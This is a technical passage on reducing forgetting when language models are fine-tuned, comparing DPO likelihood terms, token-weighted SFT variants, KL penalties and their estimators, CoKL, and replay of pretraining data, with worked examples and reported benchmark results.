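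The right weight for the likelihood term is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues point out that the DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one, while the likelihood part keeps its full weight. They calculate that at β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term's coefficient on the chosen answer is at least ten times DPO's, and that the term can move the model far from the reference. Their calculation leaves out the division by length in Pang and colleagues' version. For a 200-token answer, that version gives the likelihood term a coefficient of 1/200 = 0.005, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. The two become comparable only later, once DPO's coefficient has shrunk.

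A strong loss term for keeping the chosen answer likely can also interfere with learning the preference. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) tested DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 5, the chosen answer's log-probability never fell, but the model ranked considerably fewer pairs correctly than one trained with plain DPO.

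Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely. Their Bounded DPO replaces πθ(y⁻ | x) with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities for that answer. With an equal mixture, even reducing the trained model's probability to zero counts as a fall in log-probability of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the example where both answers become less likely, the loss then rises from 0.69 to 0.76, so training no longer favours that outcome.

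Developers can also filter the training data. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the likelihood term prevented the drop in refusal rate, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, as measured by a length-normalised score, raised the rate further. For safety training on a model that already refuses most requests, this result favours removing pairs with near-identical answers over relying on the likelihood term.

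### Why unlikely tokens dominate supervised updates

SFT has no rejected answers, but the tokens in its demonstrations affect the model unevenly. If the model gives a demonstrated token probability p, the gradient of the loss, −ln p, with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives low probability, where the demonstration differs most from the model's own output.

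| Probability of the token | SFT loss | Push on its logit under SFT | Push when weighted by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one token that the model gives a probability of 0.01 pushes about as hard as ten tokens at 0.9. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains how this differs from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model would sample the 0.01 token, and be rewarded for it, about once in a hundred attempts. SFT trains on it every time, which is equivalent to multiplying its reward by 1/p, where p is the token's probability, or by 100 in this case.

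Several methods shrink these updates by giving each token a weight wₜ, each example a weight aᵢ, or both:

L = −Σᵢ aᵢ · Σₜ wₜ · ln pₜ.

Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1.

### Weighting by probability

Wu and colleagues' Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) sets wₜ = pₜ, which cancels the factor 1/p. The software treats this weight as a constant when it calculates the gradient. As the last column of the table shows, tokens of moderate probability now contribute most to the update, and very unlikely ones contribute very little.

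Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. They also trained on the best-rated answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and then tested coding. This is a closer test of whether helpfulness training preserves old abilities. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT. But on a second test covering eight programming languages, SFT left the average almost unchanged (57.8% before, 57.6% after).

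Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) is closely related to DFT. It weights each token in proportion to e^(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives τ as the median loss in the batch. Since ℓ = −ln p, e^(−ℓ/τ) equals p^(1/τ), so TALR's weight is proportional to DFT's when τ is 1. The same survey criticises methods that rely only on probability or loss, because they can't distinguish a difficult reasoning step from a mistake in the data.

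### Weighting by uncertainty

A token can be unlikely because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it concentrates probability on a different one. Entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, distinguishes these cases because it is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call tokens with both low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". They give the example of a model that assigns high probability to "ball" where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

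When they removed tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures from the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared on their tests. Their full method keeps every token but sets

wₜ = Hₜ / ln 20,

where Hₜ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. If the model gives "ball" 0.97 and "truncated" 0.03, the entropy is 0.13 nats and the weight 0.045. If it spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the weight is 1. DFT would treat the correct token almost identically in both cases, with weights of 0.03 and 0.05.

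Diao and colleagues trained three models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 19,000 mathematics answers from a larger model. They compared their method with DFT, TALR and FLOW. FLOW, a method by Sanyal and colleagues, weights whole examples and favours those on which the original model already has a low loss. Averaged over the three models, the changes in points were:

| Method | Gain in mathematics | Drop on three general tests |
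|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| DFT | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| TALR | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| FLOW | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 9.2 | 2.0 |

Entropy weighting cut the drop by more than half while only slightly reducing learning, and FLOW cut it by about a third. DFT caused a larger drop than SFT and learned less, which conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results. The starting models may explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues used models that scored poorly before training, while two of the three models Diao and colleagues used were already tuned assistants with much higher scores. DFT lowered the strongest one's mathematics score by 4.8 points.

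When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its general abilities, which supports the idea that confident conflicts cause forgetting. But its mathematics score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6, so some of those tokens were necessary for the new task. The team also warns against using their method to correct outdated facts, because it would protect the old ones, along with anything else the model is confidently wrong about.

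### Capping the update

Proximal SFT limits how far a token's probability can rise in one stretch of training, and leaves its initial weight alone. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted it from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. A recent copy of the model, refreshed every few steps, gives each token a probability pₜ,old. The loss is

L_PSFT = −Σ min( pₜ / pₜ,old , 1 + ε ).

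Just after a refresh, the loss has the same gradient as SFT. Once a token's probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε, the token adds nothing to the gradient until the next refresh. With ε = 0.28, a token with probability 0.01 reaches its cap at 0.0128, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its cap, because 0.9 × 1.28 is more than 1. Unlikely tokens can still become likely, but moving from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about sixteen refreshes.

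Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned two assistants on long mathematical solutions. The clearest difference appeared on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit.

| Model and method | Mathematics average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 38.0 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 20.1 | 78.1 |
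| SFT | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 69.8 |

Proximal SFT taught almost as much mathematics as ordinary SFT, though the Qwen run took 1,300 steps against 700 for SFT. Starting with a short period of ordinary SFT raised Qwen's mathematics score slightly, to 48.2, but lowered its IFEval score to 55.1, so a brief uncapped phase was enough to weaken instruction following. Refreshing the comparison model also matters. When Zhu and colleagues kept the original model as the fixed comparison, Qwen retained its IFEval score but learned little, reaching 13% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 22% for SFT.

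Their test on preference data is the most relevant to helpfulness. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no assistant training, and fine-tuned it on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with SFT, with Proximal SFT, or with Proximal SFT for twice as many steps. They then applied DPO to each resulting model. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

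| First stage | AlpacaEval 2 | After DPO | Arena-Hard | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 11.8 | 23.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Proximal SFT, double steps | 12.0 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 30.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report a severe alignment tax for SFT on general tests including GSM8K, MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), while Proximal SFT largely kept the model's abilities, both before and after DPO. Before DPO, part of that advantage may reflect less learning, since the shorter Proximal SFT run scored well below SFT on Arena-Hard. The run with double the steps is a fairer comparison because it nearly matched SFT on both helpfulness tests. It still did relatively well on the general tests, though Zhu and colleagues suspect that it had begun to overfit.

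After DPO, the shorter run was the most helpful of the three. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to entropy. SFT concentrated the model's probability on the chosen answers and left DPO less room to improve, while the cap kept the distribution broader. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one dataset. Joshi and colleagues found that better settings can remove much of SFT's forgetting, which suggests that a wide search over SFT runs might narrow the gap.

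### When the unlikely tokens are the lesson

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that the tokens these methods suppress are often the ones a new task most needs to teach. Before training on the task, a model can't predict a name it has never seen or a word in a language it barely knows. They trained two models on facts about 200 invented authors and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They also measured the average drop, in points, across four general tests.

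| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain | Drop | Llama-3-8B: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0 | 9.6 | 30.5 | 9.0 |
| FLOW | 24.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| TALR | 9.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| DFT | 2.3 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 12.3 | 1.5 | 16.7 | 1.4 |

DFT forgot little on Qwen because it learned almost nothing. On both models, plain SFT with a small learning rate learned more and forgot less than TALR, and on Llama it also beat DFT on both measures. Prashant and colleagues' own remedy, FINCH, leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. Wu and colleagues had themselves found that DFT can learn less than SFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

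The objection therefore holds for new facts, at least against weights based on probability alone. It is weaker when the model already has the underlying ability and training mainly changes how it answers, as in much helpfulness training. In such cases, FLOW and entropy weighting lost little performance in Diao and colleagues' mathematics tests, and Proximal SFT lost little on UltraFeedback after longer training.

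Prashant and colleagues did not test Proximal SFT or entropy weighting on the invented authors. Both might do better than DFT. Proximal SFT's cap only delays the learning of an unlikely token, and entropy weighting would give a high weight to a token such as an invented person's birthplace, because the model should be uncertain about it. Entropy weighting is more likely to fail when the developer wants to remove a habit the model is confident in, such as a base model's tendency to keep writing after it has answered the question.

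## Penalising divergence from the original model on the training prompts

Token weights and caps change the target loss itself. Developers can instead leave the target alone and charge the model for moving away from its original answers on the training prompts, as RL on human preferences does when it maximises

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ π0).

This is the general formula L_target + λ · L_retain with the sign reversed. The KL divergence is the retention loss, and β takes the place of λ.

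### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the best possible policy under this objective, from which DPO also starts, is

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

with Z as in the derivation of DPO. Putting the formula for r(y) from that derivation into J shows why this policy is the best:

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(πθ ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when πθ equals π*. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses the distance to π* to check how well a training run optimises J.

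Suppose a prompt has one bad answer, A, and two good ones, B and C.

| Answer | Reward | π0 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e, or about 2.72, and then rescales all three. At β = 0.25 the factor is e⁴, or about 55. B and C keep their original 3:1 odds in both cases, because for any two answers a and b

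π*(a) / π*(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) infer from these odds that lowering β never helps a rare good answer catch up with a common one that earns the same reward. They also infer that a small β turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which leaves the model with practically one answer. To counter this, they raise the reward of good answers that the original model rarely gave. In the table, adding 0.25 · ln 3, or about 0.27, to C's reward at β = 0.25 would make B and C equally likely.

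### Estimating the penalty from samples

A model can give far too many different answers for software to add up the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from a few sampled answers. With u = π0(y) / πθ(y), the usual estimators are

k1 = −ln u,  k2 = ½ (ln u)²,  k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

The following table applies them to the example from the first section, in which fine-tuning changed three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The exact reverse KL was 0.20.

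| Answer | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 4 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Average over πθ | | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, and k3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value, and a good estimate of one can give a bad estimate of the other. The result depends on where the software puts the estimate. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, as PPO usually does with k1. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3. (GRPO is a common RL algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group.)

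The correct gradient pushes down the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to ln(πθ/π0), which is k1. In the table, this pushes A down with strength 0.47 and B and C up with strengths 0.69 and 1.39. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives exactly this gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that using k2 in the loss gives the same gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

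With k1 in the loss, every sampled answer gets a downward push of strength 1, whether its probability has risen or fallen. Since probabilities must add up to one, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. Tang and Munos explain that the KL divergence depends on the model both through which answers it samples and through the number calculated for each one. Differentiating the estimate captures only the second dependence.

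Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse, as the table shows. It lowers C's reward by 1.61 and A's by only 0.10, so training makes C even rarer, although C's probability has already fallen to a quarter of its original value.

With k3 in the loss, the push has strength 1 − u, which is 0.38 downwards for A, 1 upwards for B and 3 upwards for C. These pushes have the right directions but the wrong sizes. If an answer has become a hundred times more likely, the push is 0.99 instead of 4.6, and if it has become a hundred times less likely, the push is 99 instead of 4.6. For a single choice among answers, this is on average the gradient of forward KL, so GRPO's standard penalty does not apply the reverse KL in the written objective. For text made of many tokens, it is the gradient of a forward KL at each token, but calculated on text that the trained model wrote.

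In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the four combinations of k1 and k3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

| Estimator and place | Gradient for reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
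| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher with k1 in mathematics and 19% higher in college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher, respectively. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both versions, so these runs do not support using a strong penalty.

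When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001, the two stable versions reached almost the same training reward at a given distance from the original model. The trained model stayed so close to the original that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. When they instead used the penalty to pull an 8-billion-parameter model towards a much bigger one that it started far from, k3 in the loss made little progress. The choice should therefore matter most in long runs that move the model far from the original.

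The corrections above assume that the answers come from the current model. Large training systems often save time by using answers from a slightly older copy, in which case none of the four combinations is exact. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, ask how to weight the older answers to recover the exact gradient. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), k2 in the loss also becomes biased in this setting, but generally less than k1 or k3.

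### Forward KL and rare solutions

Forward KL penalises a model much more heavily than reverse KL does when training leaves almost no probability on an answer the original model would give. Many researchers conclude that forward KL keeps a model's range of solutions broader than reverse KL, which narrows it to a few.

The optimum gives only limited support to this view. With forward KL in the objective, Tang and Munos give the best policy as

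π(y) = β · π0(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the number μ makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.25, the bad answer and the two good ones from the first table end up with probabilities of 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. B and C again keep their 3:1 odds. What changes is the bad answer, which keeps 0.13 where reverse KL leaves it 0.03. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, forward KL leaves every answer at least a fifth of its original probability. This protects useful answers that the reward underrates, and it protects mistakes equally well. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the direction matters less for diversity than β, the rewards and the original probabilities do.

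Changing the divergence has made a large difference in practice. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL, a language for querying databases. The original model first answered each training prompt eight times. Prompts it got right at least six times went into a retention set, where the only loss was divergence from the original model, calculated on correct answers sampled in advance. On all other prompts, the model trained for reward with no penalty. The team tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. They compared these with ordinary reverse KL and with GRPO without a penalty.

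| Method | Bird (SQL), one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider (SQL), pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The training prompts resembled Bird. The mathematics column averages six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per question. On Bird itself, reverse KL kept rare solutions about as well as forward KL, but on the other tests forward KL and JS kept far more. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised its average over seven tests with multiple attempts from 65.4 to 67.7 without a penalty, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with JS.

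Sampling probably explains part of the advantage. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a thousand, it will seldom appear among a few answers sampled from the model being trained. The reward and a reverse-KL penalty will therefore rarely act on it, and changes to the shared weights can erase it. Answers saved from the original model, by contrast, are reused throughout training.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the new methods also exempted hard prompts from the penalty and applied it only to correct answers. In one variant, Li and colleagues used every prompt for both reward and JS divergence. Pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but the one-answer score on Bird fell to 57.4, below the score from training with no penalty. Splitting the prompts therefore seems to help learning more than retention.

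### Restricting the penalty to correct answers

A KL penalty can't tell a useful change from a harmful one. Take the same original probabilities of 0.6 for the bad answer and 0.3 and 0.1 for the good ones, and suppose that training produces one of two models:

| Model | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Full forward KL | KL among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
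| Keeps both solutions | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Nearly loses C | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Both models answer correctly 96% of the time, but the second has almost stopped producing one of the solutions. Full forward KL penalises them nearly equally, because most of it comes from the fall in the wrong answer's probability. The last column compares only the relative probabilities of B and C, so it clearly distinguishes the two models.

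*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the quantity in the last column as its penalty and calls the method CoKL. If Z0 and Zθ are the total probabilities of a correct answer before and during training, and the signs + and − mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers, full forward KL splits into three parts:

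KL(π0 ‖ πθ) = KL(Z0 ‖ Zθ) + Z0 · KL(π0⁺ ‖ πθ⁺) + (1 − Z0) · KL(π0⁻ ‖ πθ⁻).

Z0 and Zθ are distributions over right and wrong, so the first part penalises a change in how often the model is right. The third part penalises a change in how its mistakes are distributed. CoKL keeps only KL(π0⁺ ‖ πθ⁺). The best policy in the example then gives A a probability of 0, B 0.75 and C 0.25, whatever the value of β.

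Before training, the original model answers a separate set of retention prompts, and a checker discards the wrong answers. CoKL then raises the probability of the saved correct answers and subtracts the same kind of update for the current model's correct answers. Without this subtraction, the method would train the model to answer the retention prompts correctly, a task intended for the reward.

The team trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, using a reward model to score the chat answers. In the mathematics results below, 100 is the model's score before chat training and 0 is its score after chat training with no penalty. In the chat results, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training with no penalty.

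| Penalty | 0.6B: maths | Chat | 1.7B: maths | Chat | 4B: maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL | 68.4 | 85.2 | 26.4 | 101.8 | −340.1 | 78.3 |
| Full forward KL | 70.9 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 98.1 | 45.3 | 101.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 100.5 | 75.1 | 101.5 | 45.8 | 104.0 |

Most of the retention comes from forward KL. Restricting it to correct answers adds only 0.5 to 2.2 points in mathematics and 2.3 to 7.9 in chat, so CoKL's main benefit is that it interferes less with the new task. The 4-billion-parameter model with full reverse KL lost more than four times as much mathematical ability as the model with no penalty.

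CoKL needs a way to decide which answers are correct, which is easy for mathematics but hard for much of what people ask an assistant. The team suggests counting answers as correct if their reward exceeds a chosen threshold, but with a learned reward model, CoKL would also preserve answers that the reward model overrates.

### Abilities outside the training prompts

The ordinary penalty has a more basic weakness than its choice of divergence. It measures change only on the training prompts.

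In the two-weight model from the first section, training on the new question lowered w₁ from 1 to 0, left w₂ at 0 and so spoiled the old answer, w₁ + w₂. Suppose the developer adds a penalty for changing the output on the new question, and uses squared errors with equal weights:

L = w₁² + (w₁ − 1)².

Training now stops at w₁ = 0.5, which gives 0.5 on both questions. The penalty protects the old answer only by preventing the model from fully learning the new one. A penalty on the old question would avoid this compromise.

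The SQL experiment shows the same gap in a real model. Compared with no penalty, reverse KL on SQL prompts raised pass@16 on Bird from 67.7 to 71.8 but lowered the mathematics average from 52.4 to 48.5. Forward KL and JS preserved mathematics performance even though they also used only SQL prompts, so protection can spread to other abilities through the shared weights, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Raising β is not a reliable fix, since OpenAI found with InstructGPT that even much larger KL weights did not restore all the lost scores.

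Developers can compute the penalty on prompts from earlier tasks, as the CoKL team did, but they can also train on those prompts directly. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) describes a method called CPR, which has the current model answer earlier prompts again and trains it on those answers. CPR worked better than a KL penalty on the same prompts, though the penalty's weight was only 0.001.

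### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Many recent recipes for teaching models to reason by RL set β to zero. Liu and colleagues report that DAPO, a widely used method from 2025, removed the KL term to improve performance. Other recipes removed it to let the model explore more freely.

The penalty holds a model back most on problems that it rarely solves. Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.25, even the best policy under reverse KL solves it only 36% of the time. At β = 0.1, that rises to more than 99%. A real model incurs a larger penalty than this calculation implies, because it also changes in ways that do not help it solve the problem. If its solutions are 5,000 tokens long and each token adds 0.01 nats, the divergence is 50 nats. If the software sums the penalty over tokens, β = 0.02 then cancels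 the entire reward. Li and colleagues found that their SQL model learned no better than with DAPO when the reverse-KL weight was above 0.02.

The penalty is also less necessary when a program checks the model's final result. In RL on human preferences, the penalty stops the model from drifting towards answers that a reward model scores too highly, but a checking program makes fewer such errors. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with RL forget little even without the penalty. Dropping it also avoids running a second copy of the model on every answer.

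There are still reasons to keep a small penalty. At β = 0, the objective gives the same score to a model that splits its probability between two correct solutions and to one that has lost the second. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can keep training stable when the answers come from older copies of the model. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20. At β = 0.005, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable.

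Another option is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Liu and colleagues, who use this method in a recipe called ProRL, credit it with solving the performance problem while still preventing overfitting. In theory, k rounds of training with weight β reach the same policy as a single round with weight β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 would turn the original probabilities in the first table into those in its last column. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which the two approaches did get matching scores from the reward model, but resetting the reference gave significantly better answers by the true reward. The drawback for retention is that the new reference may already have forgotten something, and the penalty then holds the model close to it.

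## Mixing earlier data back into training

A developer can also include earlier data, or a substitute for it, in the loss alongside the new data, as in the repair of the two-weight model. Researchers call this replay.

### InstructGPT's pretraining term

OpenAI used replay to repair InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with PPO. After this stage, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on four public tests: SQuAD and DROP, which require answering questions about a passage; HellaSwag, which requires picking the most likely continuation of a description; and French-to-English translation.

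The repair was an extra term in the RL objective:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( πθ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ ln πθ(z) ].

The first average is over users' prompts x and the model's sampled answers y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so γ serves the same purpose as the retention weight λ. When γ is zero, the objective is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues called the version with the pretraining term PPO-ptx.

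PPO-ptx greatly reduced the drops in score on the four tests, and human raters liked its answers about as much as those from plain PPO. However, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts users had written for the original GPT-3. The smallest PPO-ptx model was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The formula helps explain why raising β did not restore all the lost scores. More than 96% of the users' prompts were in English, so a KL penalty on them does little to protect translation from French. The penalty's reference model, π_SFT, had also already been fine-tuned once, so even a perfect match to it would preserve any damage from that round. The pretraining term avoids both limitations because it uses pretraining data instead of users' prompts and does not depend on π_SFT.

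### How much pretraining text is enough

In supervised fine-tuning, developers can get the same effect by mixing pretraining text into the training data. If a share p of the examples comes from pretraining, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) · L_target + p · L_pretraining.

If a share p of the training data is earlier data, the loss is proportional to L_target + λ · L_retain, with λ = p / (1 − p), so a share of 1% corresponds to a λ of about 0.01.

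An amount that small would not matter in one simplified setting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that can only adjust how it splits its probability between old and new kinds of output. Training on new examples alone drives the old kind's share to zero. If 1% of the examples were old, the best split would give the old kind only 1%. A language model mostly avoids this problem because its output also depends on the prompt. It can continue an encyclopedia article in the old way and answer a chat message in the new way, so replay only has to prevent the changes made for one from harming the other.

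Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay this takes. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of writing, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. They tried shares of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, which made 1,500 runs in all, and evaluated each run at the step where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind. The following law predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

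L_after = L_before + A · D^b / ( (1 + B·p) · N )^a + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted separately for each kind of writing. Forgetting increases with D, because a larger dataset takes more steps to learn, and decreases with N. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B·p times larger.

For code from GitHub, A is 85, B is 1,512, a is 0.61, b is 0.33 and E is 0.05. With a model of 334 million parameters and 30 million tokens of code, the middle term is 0.158 nats without replay. At a replay share of 1%, 1 + B·p is 16.1, so the middle term is divided by 16.1 to the power 0.61, or 5.45, and falls to 0.029 nats. The total rise in loss, including E, falls from 0.21 nats to 0.08. Replay cannot remove E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate being higher during fine-tuning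 than at the end of pretraining, so even further training on pure pretraining text would raise the loss a little.

The next table gives the middle term for the same model and the same amount of data. The last column gives the share that would reduce that term to 0.02 nats. The results are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Fine-tuning text | A | B | a | b | No replay | 1% replay | Share needed for 0.02 |
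|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 389 | 9,135 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.013 | 0.6% |
| European Parliament records | 1,043 | 1,849 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 2.0% |
| Enron company emails | 51 | 1,560 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 5.9% |
| GitHub code | 85 | 1,512 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.029 | 1.9% |
| Scientific papers | 1,523 | 544 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 2.2% |
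| English Wikipedia | 239 | 287 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 1.0% |

The mathematics problems, which differ a lot from ordinary web text, cause the most forgetting without replay but need the smallest share of earlier data to prevent it. The emails need the largest share, slightly above the 5% that Bethune and colleagues tested. For most other datasets, 1% removes most of the forgetting and 2% brings it close to the target.

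At these shares, replay hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. It also used little data. In one run with a 1% share, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by its best step. But the variety of the replayed text still matters. When the team gave the smallest model a lot of new text to learn and only a small pool of pretraining tokens to replay, the model saw those tokens so often that it overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

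For a developer training an assistant, mixing in 1% pretraining data is a starting point. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on documents rather than answers to requests, and they measured forgetting only by average loss, which can hide the collapse of a single ability. Their models had also seen only about 100 pretraining tokens per parameter. Some small models today have seen far more and may have less spare capacity as a result.

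### When replay improves the new task

Bethune and colleagues say that adding pretraining data is customary. Kotha and Liang (2026) write in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that developers rarely do this in supervised fine-tuning because they don't expect it to help with the new task. Kotha and Liang's experiments show that adding pretraining data can help with the new task.

Kotha and Liang pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. In some runs, they used replay, mixing more web text into fine-tuning, and shortened pretraining so that every run took the same total number of steps. They carefully tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for the runs without replay. Even so, some amount of replay lowered the loss on unseen target text in all three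 cases. To reach the same loss, a model without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much target data in the best case, but only 1.09 times as much for code.

They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The first learned to navigate websites from a limited set of human demonstrations. It scored 32.9% without replay. Mixing in general instruction-following data improved this by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. They trained the second on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying general web text improved its accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%.

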